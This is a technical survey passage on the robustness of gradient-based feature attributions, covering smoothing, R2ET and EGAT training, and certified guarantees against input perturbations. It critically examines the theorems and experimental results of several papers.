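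Established methods fail in different ways. SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency map over noisy copies of the input, gives $2x$ for this model. This is continuous but zero at $x=0$, where the user could succeed by moving in either direction. For $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of zero, the IG score is $f(x)-1$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. Suppose a user at $x=2$ wants to halve the output and can move by 1. The negative score points left, but moving left to 1 raises the output from 0.018 to 0.37, and only a move to the right helps. However, IG was designed to account for the change in output from the baseline, not to advise users where to go next, which is how Fokkema and colleagues read its sign.

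Counterfactual explanations give the user the nearest input with the desired outcome. They provide recourse, but a small change in the user's input can change the explanation abruptly. If a model approves everyone outside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, the explanation for an applicant at $(0.01,0)$ is to move right, while for an almost identical applicant at $(-0.01,0)$ it is to move left.

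Fokkema and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. The website scores each picture by the square of this difference. In one rejected picture, the user could have succeeded by making the background darker, but the gradient methods gave every pixel an attribution of zero, and none of the other methods gave useful advice either.

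The impossibility does not hold for every individual model. For a classifier with one preferred outcome, Fokkema and colleagues proved that the shortest route to approval is a continuous and recourse-sensitive explanation if the set of approved inputs is convex, which means that the straight line between any two approved inputs contains only approved inputs. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition. Giving the user all the options as a set also avoids the impossibility, because a set of directions can change gradually where a single direction has to jump.

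A developer who trains for stability can choose the model as well as the explanation, but may lose accuracy. Suppose that applicants qualify whenever $x\le-1$ or $x\ge1$. A correct model has two separate approval regions, so the shortest route to approval changes direction at $x=0$. With a model that approves only $x\ge1$, the developer can always advise applicants to increase $x$, but the model rejects every qualified applicant with $x\le-1$. If a developer has to choose between recourse and stability, Fokkema and colleagues recommend recourse.

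### Stability and faithfulness

Smoothing the attribution can also stabilise explanations. It leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but may make the explanation less faithful to the model. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, conclude that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so robust models automatically have robust explanations. For other models, they proved that smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful, and they established this trade-off for SmoothGrad.

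The first claim depends on the definition of robustness. If robustness only means that no attacker can change the predicted class, the ripple function $1+0.01\sin(x/0.001)$ is a counterexample. A robust model must also have well-behaved gradients for its explanations to be stable.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied the same trade-off for a different kind of stability, which is how little a map changes when the network is trained on different data. They point out that this stability does not imply resistance to attacks on the input. They prove upper limits on the instability and on the fidelity error, which is the distance between the smoothed map and the original one. As the noise level $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad grows, the limit on instability falls, while the limit on fidelity error rises in proportion to $\sigma$.

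Upper bounds alone cannot prove that a trade-off occurs. In the toy model $1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2$, the gradient is a linear function of the input, so the noise averages out and SmoothGrad equals the saliency map for every $\sigma$. The fidelity error is zero, but smoothing does nothing to stop an attacker from swapping the two features. In the ripple, by contrast, noise with $\sigma=0.003$ reduces a slope of 10 to 0.11, which makes the explanation much more stable but gives it a fidelity error of 9.89.

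The experiments provide better evidence. Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and two on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs, then compared the maps from each pair. More smoothing consistently brought the maps closer to each other and took them further from the unsmoothed originals. The sets of 500 highest-scored pixels also overlapped more, so the result was not just an effect of smaller gradients. For saliency maps on ImageNet, the intersection of the two sets divided by their union rose from 0.061 to 0.122, which means the networks shared roughly 11 per cent of their top pixels before smoothing and still only 22 per cent after it.

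A large fidelity error does not always make an explanation less faithful. At the steepest point of the ripple, the saliency map correctly gives a slope of 10, but moving the input by 0.1 hardly changes the output. A smoothed slope close to zero better describes the effect of such a move. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone investigating a misclassification may need the exact map, while someone looking for general patterns in the data may prefer the stable one.

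Replacing the activation function after training has a similar drawback, because the explanation then comes from a substitute for the original model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) calls the difference between the two models' explanations the explanation gap. For example, ReLU has a slope of 1 at $x=0.1$, while softplus with $\beta=10$ has a slope of 0.73 there. A model trained with a smooth activation from the start has no such gap, because the explanation comes from the same model that makes the predictions. R2ET and adversarial training also avoid the gap because they change the model itself, so any drawback is more likely to be lower accuracy.

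### What R2ET costs

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They say they reported another model only if its AUC was close to the ordinary model's. By their account, the lowest AUC they allowed was the same as the ordinary model's on COMPAS, MNIST and ROCT, one point lower on Adult, Bank and CIFAR-10, and two points lower on the ADHD and BP brain networks.

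The detailed results for ADHD don't match this description. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.766 and the stated minimum was 0.74, but full R2ET reached only 0.717. The two versions without a Hessian term were slightly lower, at about 0.71. R2ET's large lead in top-k overlap on ADHD therefore came with an AUC about five points below the ordinary model's. On BP, the two models had nearly the same AUC, 0.683 for R2ET and 0.681 for the ordinary model.

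Combining these AUC figures with the overlap under the ranking attack gives a Pareto front of five models for ADHD:

| Training | Top-k overlap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5% | 0.766 |
| Hessian penalty | 58.2% | 0.762 |
| R2ET-mm | 58.8% | 0.759 |
| Adversarial | 59.4% | 0.733 |
| R2ET | 71.6% | 0.717 |

The Hessian penalty raises overlap by 13 points and lowers AUC by less than half a point. Switching from the Hessian penalty to R2ET raises overlap by another 13 points but lowers AUC by 4.5 points. Like model B, the adversarially trained model is on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum of overlap and AUC selects it. Requiring at least 59 per cent overlap does.

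Small differences in clean AUC mean little. Adversarial training had a clean AUC of 0.733 in the experiment with the ranking attack and 0.765 in the one with the distance attack, although the attack should not affect this value.

Chen and colleagues plotted overlap against AUC for MNIST, ADHD and BP, leaving out the adversarial baseline. At least one version of R2ET was on the Pareto front in every plot. On MNIST, the versions on the front lost less than two points of AUC and gained more than 20 points of overlap. For ADHD, Chen and colleagues take R2ET's position as a sign that a model can have both high precision and robust explanations. The five-point loss of AUC suggests a trade-off instead, at least among the models they trained.

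The paper also reports faithfulness on six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the average change in the predicted probability when the top features are removed, so higher values are better. R2ET raised it on all six, for example from 0.16 to 0.26 on MNIST. Another measure is the smallest share of top features whose removal changes the predicted class, so lower values are better. R2ET lowered this share on Bank, MNIST and ADHD but raised it on Adult, COMPAS and BP. Overall, there is no clear sign that R2ET made explanations less faithful. But comprehensiveness also depends on how steeply the probability falls, and R2ET's gap term rewards large slopes, so some of the increase may not reflect better explanations.

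### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Stable attributions can still highlight the wrong part of an image. In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, proposed a method (EGAT) that tries to make attributions both stable and meaningful. Two of its developers, Chao Chen and Xiangwen Liao, also worked on R2ET. The loss has four parts:

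$$L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{egl}}+\lambda_3L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

The first is the ordinary prediction loss. The second compares the original input $x$ with an adversarial one, $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\lambda_4\big\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is a Grad-CAM map, a coarse heat map that sums the outputs of a convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, and keeps only positive values. The attack that produces $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ maximises the prediction loss. An attack on the explanation may use a quite different perturbation, as in the toy model, and EGAT does not search for such a perturbation.

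The third part, $L_{\mathrm{egl}}$, compares the Grad-CAM map with a guide map that marks where the model should look. Earlier methods used masks drawn by people. EGAT avoids that expense by using a greyscale copy of the image, which Chen and colleagues expect to bring out the edges of objects. But a greyscale copy records brightness, so if the image shows a black dog in front of a white wall, this term rewards the model for highlighting the wall.

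The last part, $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$, uses blends of two training images from the same class. It trains the model to classify each blend correctly and to give it an attribution close to the two images' attributions blended in the same proportions. It also penalises the 1-norm of the attribution, which favours sparse maps.

The tests used ResNet-50 networks on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and scenes from the VLCS benchmark and four from wildlife cameras at different locations. The attack was PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 0.02. EGAT was more accurate under attack than all seven comparison methods on every dataset. On LabelMe, for example, it kept 55.7 per cent accuracy, while no other method kept more than 7.3. Its clean accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training on five datasets and at most 1.1 points lower on the other three. Training took 16 per cent longer.

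Most of this robustness does not come from the guide map. In an ablation, Chen and colleagues trained a version without $L_{\mathrm{egl}}$ to see what it contributes. The table compares this version with full EGAT. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted probability when only the top pixels remain, so lower values are better. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, no guide | Accuracy under attack, EGAT | Comprehensiveness, no guide | Comprehensiveness, EGAT | Sufficiency, no guide | Sufficiency, EGAT |
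|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5 | 97.3 | 98.2 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 4.2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 26.3 | 19.7 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 7.0 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 13.0 | 47.6 | 45.2 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| Location 38 | 9.8 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 26.3 |
| Location 43 | 16.4 | 49.6 | 48.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 41.9 | 65.5 |
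| Location 46 | 3.6 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 33.1 | 52.1 |
| Location 100 | 12.1 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 59.7 | 86.5 | 43.2 | 51.3 |

Adding the guide lowered accuracy under attack on five datasets, by up to 7 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a small loss in exchange for much better explanations, citing Caltech101 and Location 46, but over all eight datasets comprehensiveness rose on four and fell on four, and sufficiency got worse on six. The guide raised clean accuracy on LabelMe from 74.1 to 78.7 per cent.

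Another version of EGAT left out $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$. Its accuracy under attack was far lower on most datasets, but its clean accuracy was usually higher than full EGAT's, by 2.6 points at Location 100 and 2.0 at Location 38. This suggests that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, an effect that is not visible in the comparison with ordinary training.

None of the reported measures tests attribution stability. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use the attribution of a single input, so they can't show whether an attack moves the attribution to different pixels. The only evidence about stability is a set of heat maps for three photographs of dogs, before and after an attack. EGAT's maps stay on the dog while those of the other methods scatter, but the attack targeted the prediction rather than the attribution, and three images are too few to generalise from.

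The ablations do not answer the question either. Chen and colleagues never removed only the attribution term in $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and they never removed $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$. With their settings, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_4=0.2$, the attribution term has an overall weight of only 0.1. The experiments do not show whether this term makes attributions much more stable or has no effect.

Good comprehensiveness scores also do not show that a model relies on the right evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested related methods in a setting where models could learn a misleading shortcut, and found that explanations were not necessarily more faithful when they were more plausible or when the model was more robust. It also notes that an explanation can be faithful even when the model relies on the wrong evidence.

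Chen and colleagues also trained on one VLCS collection and tested on the other three. EGAT had the best average rank over the twelve combinations, 2.2, followed by SGDrop, a method that hides the most salient features during training, at 2.8. The ranking may be unreliable, because some figures for the other methods appear twice, in what looks like a copying error. SGDrop, for instance, has an accuracy of 40.85 per cent both when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09 and in the reverse case. Its figures also repeat in this way for two other pairs of collections, and those of another method, DRE, repeat for the same three pairs.

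Better guides improved accuracy. For networks that appear to have been trained on Caltech101, replacing the greyscale guide with masks drawn by people raised accuracy on VOC2007 from 46.6 to 56.8 per cent, while adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide lowered accuracy to 41.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound for a loss that includes changes in the attribution.

### The attacker's objectives

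An attacker has a separate objective for each pair of a top-$k$ feature and a lower-ranked one, so an MNIST image with $k=50$ has 36,700 objectives. The attacker wants to make the gap in importance negative for at least one pair, but doesn't know in advance which pair will be easiest. Minimising the sum of the gaps can fail because the sum may reach a minimum while every gap is still positive.

In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen and colleagues analyse an attack that tries to reduce all the gaps at once while keeping the input and the outputs nearly unchanged. At each iteration, it approximates the gaps by linear functions and looks for a small step that improves every objective. It stops near a critical point, where no small step gives much improvement on at least one of them. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the attack reaches such a point after at most

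$$\left\lceil (h_{\mathrm{up}}-h_{\mathrm{low}})\,\frac{\kappa}{\xi^2}\right\rceil$$

iterations. Here $h_{\mathrm{up}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{low}}$ are the largest and smallest values that any of the gaps can take, $\xi$ is the tolerance for stopping, and $\kappa$ does not depend on $\xi$. The theorem requires the gaps to be bounded and the gaps and outputs to have continuous derivatives.

Chen and colleagues conclude that wider gaps make attacks harder because they tend to increase $h_{\mathrm{up}}-h_{\mathrm{low}}$, but the theorem does not support this. It gives only an upper limit on the number of iterations, so a larger difference means only that the attack might take longer. If the limit rises from 100 iterations to 1,000, the attack may still succeed after five. Showing that attacks are hard would require a lower limit that holds for every attack, not just this one.

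Two features also need not have swapped at a critical point. The linear score $2x_1+x_2$ has a gap of 1 everywhere, so no attack can swap its features. Yet every input is a critical point, $h_{\mathrm{up}}-h_{\mathrm{low}}$ is zero, and the theorem's limit is zero iterations. In the toy model, the gap ranges from −0.41 to 2.41 within a distance of 0.1 from the origin, so the limit is positive and an attacker can swap the features. A higher limit therefore does not imply more robust explanations.

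The features can also swap before the gap reaches a critical point. In the toy model, they swap after a move of 0.07 in the worst direction, but the gap keeps falling beyond that. The number of iterations needed to reach a critical point is therefore a poor measure of when the first swap happens. Chen and colleagues note that a gap may never fall below zero and that the attack can fail.

The experiments give more support to the idea that thickness matters. For R2ET models on COMPAS and four other datasets, Chen and colleagues found these correlations with the number of iterations before an attack succeeded:

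| Data | Success for the attacker | Correlation with thickness | Correlation with Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | First swap | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | First swap | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | Overlap below 80% | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| ADHD | Overlap below 80% | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| BP | Overlap below 80% | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The definition of success differs because, for images and brain networks, nearly every attack swapped a pair of features in the first iteration. With tens of thousands of pairs, some gaps are always very narrow. The first swap, which the theory uses to define robustness, is therefore not very informative for these datasets, and a model can have a pair swapped immediately and still keep most of its top features.

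The correlation is strongest on the two tables of personal records, which have the fewest features. On BP, the correlation of 0.50 means thickness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the number of iterations. The earlier caveats about how thickness was measured apply to all these figures.

Thickness also helped to distinguish between training methods. Chen and colleagues compared them on six datasets, and on each one the model with the highest overlap had the greatest average thickness or tied for it. But models with the same thickness can still differ in ways that a user would notice. On MNIST, R2ET had a thickness of 0.9949 both with and without its Hessian term, but the overlaps differed by about three points.

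## Guarantees for perturbations of a single input

An explanation that withstands one attack may not withstand a stronger one. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain size will succeed. Chen and colleagues derived two guarantees for R2ET, their method of training for a stable top $k$. The first is sound but very hard to compute for a deep network, and the second is a probability bound that is vacuous for realistic values. Other researchers add random noise to the input to obtain certificates that are practical to compute, but these apply to a smoothed version of the explanation.

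### R2ET's certified radius

Let $h(x,i,j)$ again be the gap between two features' scores and $H_i$ row $i$ of the input Hessian. If the input moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the gap changes by

$$h(x+\delta,i,j)-h(x,i,j)=\int_0^1 \big(H_i-H_j\big)(x+t\delta)^\top\delta\,dt .$$

The gap can therefore shrink by at most the length of $\delta$ times the largest value of $\|H_i-H_j\|$ along the way. It stays positive for every pair if

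$$\|\delta\|\ <\ \min_{i,j}\ \frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|},$$

where the maximum covers a ball around $x$ that contains the perturbation. This is Proposition 4.5 in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*. Unlike the lower bound on ranking thickness, it involves no first-order approximation.

Suppose the top feature leads two others by 0.3 and 0.7, and the corresponding curvature differences are at most 2 and 5. The radii are $0.3/2=0.15$ and $0.7/5=0.14$, so the pair with the larger gap has the smaller radius, which sets the certificate. Doubling the smaller gap to 0.6 would lower the R2ET loss but leave the certificate at 0.14. Reducing the larger curvature difference from 5 to 4 would raise the certificate to 0.15.

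The proposition covers the whole ranking, so it also includes the two lower features. Their gap is 0.4, and by the triangle inequality their Hessian rows differ by at least 3 somewhere in the ball, which gives a radius of at most 0.133. A user who sees only the top feature can ignore this pair and keep the radius of 0.14.

In the toy model $1+2x_1+x_2+10x_1x_2$, the gap between the two scores is 1 at the origin and the curvature difference is 14.1 everywhere, so the radius is 0.071. An attacker must move the input exactly that far, to $(0.05,-0.05)$, to make the scores equal, at 1.5 each. Because the scores tie at the radius itself, the inequality has to be strict, although Chen and colleagues print it with $\le$.

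Unlike ranking thickness, the radius does not depend on the scale of the scores, because rescaling multiplies the gaps and the curvature by the same factor. However, it applies to signed gradients, whereas Chen and colleagues rank features by absolute value for tables and images. The function $2x_1-x_2+5(x_1+x_2)^2$ has scores of 2 and −1 at the origin and two identical Hessian rows, so its certified radius is infinite. Lowering both features by 0.03 changes the scores to 1.4 and −1.6, so the second feature's score now has the larger absolute value.

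### Why the radius is hard to compute

Chen and colleagues adapted their proof from a result about predictions in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017). That paper gives a lower bound, specific to each input, on the size of the change needed to flip a classifier's decision. The bound compares the predicted class's lead over the other classes with the difference between the gradients of the class scores. To apply it to explanations, Chen and colleagues replace class scores with feature scores and gradients with second derivatives.

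The extra derivative makes the guarantee much more demanding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a guarantee for predictions requires only that the classifier be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. ReLU networks satisfy this. A guarantee for explanations requires the gradient to be Lipschitz continuous, and ReLU networks fail this condition because their gradient is discontinuous.

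Carelessly applying the formula to the piecewise linear function $\max(2x_1+x_2,\;x_1+2x_2)$ would give an infinite radius, even though a move of just over 0.0007 from $(1.001,1)$ swaps the ranking of the two features. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes how Lee and colleagues instead calculated, for ReLU networks, the distance to the edge of the region in which the network is linear. The saliency map does not change within that distance.

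A smooth activation function makes the formula valid, but then the choice of ball matters. Take the smooth version of the same function,

$$\frac1\beta\ln\!\left(e^{\beta(2x_1+x_2)}+e^{\beta(x_1+2x_2)}\right),$$

with $\beta=1{,}000$, at the point $(2,1)$. The gap is 1, and the features tie at a distance of 0.707. A ball of radius 1 includes the line where they tie, where the curvature difference is 707, so the certificate is only 0.0014. A ball of radius 0.69 stops just short of the line. There the curvature is negligible, and the certificate is the full 0.69.

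Finding the largest curvature in a ball is difficult for a deep network. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries at each point, and Chen and colleagues calculated exact Hessians only for their tabular datasets because of the computation required. Checking a sample of points does not certify the radius, because the sample can miss the highest curvature, which would make the radius too large.

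Chen and colleagues also tried training a model to enlarge the ratio directly, but the 2022 version of their paper reports that the second-order term in the denominator made training unstable and that the training hardly converged. R2ET therefore uses separate terms to reward large gaps and penalise the Hessian, both measured only at the training input. This encourages a larger radius but doesn't guarantee one.

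### The statistical theorem

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 concerns random perturbations of a single input $x$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$ around $x$. Its sample consists of the $m=k(n-k)$ pairs of a top feature and a lower one for that input. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for inputs the model has not seen, although it resembles a generalisation bound.

The theorem compares two risks. The true risk is the average share of pairs that a random perturbation puts in the wrong order:

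$$R^{\text{true}}=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[I_i(x')<I_j(x')\big]\right].$$

The stricter empirical risk $\hat R_u$ is the share of pairs in which the top feature leads by less than a margin $u$ at the original input. If two pairs have gaps of 0.3 and 0.7, the risk is 0 at $u=0.2$, one half at $u=0.5$ and 1 at $u=1$.

For any deviation $\gamma>0$, the appendix gives the bound

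$$\Pr\big\{R^{\text{true}}\ge\hat R_u+\gamma\big\}\ \le\ 2\,\mathcal N\!\left(\mathcal F,\frac{\gamma u}{8}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\gamma^2}{\chi}\right).$$

The main text leaves out the factor of 2. The covering number $\mathcal N$ is the number of balls of radius $\gamma u/8$ needed to cover $\mathcal F$, the class of saliency maps that training can choose from. For the theorem to apply to R2ET, $\mathcal F$ must include the maps of all the networks that training could produce. Chen and colleagues instead describe it as a class of maps for a given model, which has only one saliency map.

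The chromatic number $\chi$ of a dependency graph accounts for dependence between the scores of feature pairs. Each point in the graph is a feature pair, and a line joins any two pairs whose scores depend on each other. $\chi$ is the smallest number of groups needed to sort the pairs so that no group contains two connected pairs. The ratio $m/\chi$ acts as the effective sample size.

As printed, the probability is taken over a random draw that affects neither risk. In the toy model, suppose $\mathcal D$ adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature. The two features swap in 7.9 per cent of draws, so the true risk is 0.079. At the origin the gap is 1, so with $u=0.5$ the empirical risk is 0. The true risk therefore exceeds the empirical risk by more than 0.05, whatever the draw.

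The proof makes sense if the empirical risk is computed at a random perturbed input $x'$ instead of at $x$. The theorem then bounds the probability that one random neighbour of $x$ looks much more stable than the neighbourhood is on average. This is weaker than what Chen and colleagues want, because training widens the gaps at $x$, so $x$ is not representative of its neighbourhood.

Even on this reading, the theorem is about average perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 784 pixels has a typical length of 0.28, but it moves the input by only about 0.01 in any particular direction. An attacker can move the input the full 0.28 in the worst direction.

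### The bound for Adult

The Adult dataset has 28 features, and Chen and colleagues use $k=8$, which gives $8\times20=160$ pairs. The following table shows the bound at a deviation of 0.1 for a single fixed saliency map, which makes the covering number 1.

| Assumption | $\chi$ | Effective sample size | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs independent | 1 | 160 | 0.08 |
| Feature scores independent | 20 | 8 | 1.70 |
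| All pairs dependent | 160 | 1 | 1.96 |

A probability never exceeds 1, so the bounds in the last two rows are vacuous. Without the factor of 2, the last bound would be 0.98, which is hardly better.

The first row is impossible because the feature pairs (1, 9) and (1, 10) both use the score of feature 1. The second row follows from a result for ranking problems in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022), where two pairs are dependent if they share an item. The (fractional) chromatic number is then the larger of the two group sizes, here 20. This row could apply to a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, with independent noise in each one.

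A neural network mixes its features, so the last row is the realistic one. Every score comes from the same model and perturbed input, so a single change can reverse many gaps at once. Chen and colleagues say that the dependency graph is generally unknown and give $2\exp(-2\gamma^2)$ as the approximate worst case. This expression is below 1 only for deviations $\gamma$ above 0.59, and it is still 0.27 at the largest possible deviation, 1. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) notes a similar problem with its own bounds, which become trivial when the chromatic number is half the sample size.

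The covering number weakens the bound further. The networks for Adult have hundreds of weights, but suppose that the class of maps had only one adjustable number, between 0 and 1, and that the distance between two maps was the difference between their numbers. With $u=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, each ball would have a radius of 0.00625, so covering the class would take 80 balls. Even with 160 independent pairs, the bound would be $2\times80\times e^{-3.2}=6.5$.

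A much simpler way to estimate the true risk of a trained model is to draw independent perturbations from $\mathcal D$, record the share of swapped pairs for each, and average the shares. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 draws are enough to come within 0.1 of the true risk with 95 per cent probability. Dependence between pairs does not matter, because each draw supplies one number and the draws are independent.

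### Preserved features and wider margins

The theorem also assumes that $\mathcal D$ "preserves the salient features". If this means that the same features stay in the model's top $k$, the true risk is zero by assumption and the theorem is trivial. The assumption is more useful if an outside standard determines which features are salient, as labels do in a ranking problem. But R2ET has no such standard, since it preserves whatever ranking the model already has.

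Chen and colleagues use the theorem to justify widening the gaps. A wider gap permits a larger $u$ at the same empirical risk. A larger $u$ means larger balls, so fewer are needed to cover the class. They say this holds however training widens the gaps.

A wider gap does not necessarily make explanations more stable. Multiplying a map by a constant greater than one widens its gaps but leaves the rankings, and so the true risk, unchanged. If every map in $\mathcal F$ is scaled by the same factor, the covering balls grow in proportion to the class, so the number needed stays the same. If $\mathcal F$ is fixed and contains both the original and the scaled map, the bound is better for the scaled map, although its explanations are no more stable. The certified radius accounts for scaling because it measures the gap relative to how fast the scores change.

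### Certificates from random smoothing

Random smoothing does not require knowing the curvature. Levine and colleagues adapted the technique from certified classifiers in 2019. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, calculate an attribution with scores between 0 and 1 for each copy, and average the scores.

Let $\bar s_i(x)$ be the average score of feature $i$, and let $\Phi$ be the distribution function of the standard normal. Moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and most copies have counterparts in both clouds. Levine and colleagues proved that $\Phi^{-1}(\bar s_i)$ therefore changes by at most $r/\sigma$. One feature can lose this much while another gains it, so feature $i$ stays at least level with feature $j$ for every perturbation of length up to

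$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar s_i(x)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar s_j(x)\big)\Big].$$

For example, average scores of 0.9 and 0.3 with $\sigma=0.15$ give a radius of 0.135. The result holds for any attribution with bounded scores, including the saliency map of a ReLU network.

In the toy model, let the top feature in each noisy copy score 1 and the other score 0. With $\sigma=0.05$, the first feature averages 0.921 and the second averages 0.079. The formula gives a radius of 0.071, the same as Proposition 4.5, but uses no second derivatives. The two agree exactly because the inputs where the features swap all lie on one side of a straight line, but in general the certificate is conservative.

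The same comparison gives a certificate for top-$k$ overlap. Suppose $k=10$ and the sixth-highest feature leads the fourteenth by enough that they cannot swap. If a feature from fourteenth place or below enters the top 10, the original top six are still at least level with it, so they stay in the top 10 too (setting ties aside). Otherwise, only the features in places 11 to 13 can enter, and they displace at most three of the original ten. In either case, at least six of the original ten remain.

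In practice, these guarantees need many noisy copies. SmoothGrad typically uses about 50, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does to reduce noise in its maps. For a 224-by-224 colour image, Levine and colleagues calculated that with 50 copies, two average scores must differ by at least 0.79 before a 95 per cent guarantee can separate them. They used 8,192 copies, which reduced the minimum difference to about 0.06.

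Ordinary SmoothGrad still gave guarantees too weak to be useful. Levine and colleagues solved this by sparsifying each noisy map before averaging, setting its highest scores to 1 and the rest to 0. A feature's average score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top. This produced useful certificates on ImageNet, but only for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, as in the early demonstrations, has a length of about 12 on the 0 to 1 scale, about 400 times the certified limit.

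Levine and colleagues also tested adversarial training on MNIST. When the explanation was attacked, the average overlap was 57.3 per cent without adversarial training and 58.5 per cent with adversarial training on predictions. Adversarial training on explanations raised it above 80 per cent, but without a certificate. The small gain from training on predictions is less favourable to ordinary adversarial training than the 2019 experiments on attribution penalties, which used a different attack, budget and attribution.

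Later work extended the approach to other kinds of perturbation and noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, derived top-$k$ certificates for other norms, including the $\ell_\infty$ norm common in attacks. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* replaces Gaussian noise with noise drawn uniformly from a ball. On 5,000 ImageNet examples, either kind of smoothing barely changed how well IG located the right object in a grid of images. The localisation score was 0.402 without smoothing, 0.409 with uniform noise and 0.411 with Gaussian noise.

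### Pixel-level certificates

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately, whereas the earlier certificates give one number for a whole image. The method marks each pixel in a noisy copy of the image as important if it ranks in the top $K$ per cent and as unimportant otherwise. It certifies a pixel if the mark is the same in more than a share $\tau$ of the possible noisy copies, and abstains otherwise. The certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.10 at the paper's usual settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$.

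Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. On a ResNet-18, saliency maps and IG had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, did best there. The experiment did not compare training methods, so it does not show how much R2ET or adversarial training would raise the share of certified pixels for saliency maps.

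A map can have a high certified share, which includes pixels certified as unimportant, and still be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient attributions at the last spatial layer of the ResNet-18, the maps had nearly constant grid patterns and very high certified shares, but located the right object no better than chance.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels. An attacker may still be able to rearrange the original saliency map completely. R2ET's certified radius applies to the original map, but the radius is hard to calculate for a large network. A developer who wants a guarantee for a large model today therefore has to show users the smoothed map.

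### Other meanings of stability

In some recent guarantees, "stability" has a different meaning. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if adding a few more features does not change the model's prediction. The input stays the same, so this property is closer to a test of whether the selected features are sufficient.

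That method smooths the classifier by averaging its predictions over inputs with randomly removed features. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that its guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier and are often conservative, and that smoothing reduces accuracy. They instead add random features to the explanation and measure how often the original classifier keeps its prediction. This needs no smoothing, and 185 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

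However, sampling can miss rare failures. If 29 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, the user can be 95 per cent confident that at most 10 per cent of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify "hard" stability, but they define hard stability to mean that no addition changes the prediction, which sampling cannot establish.

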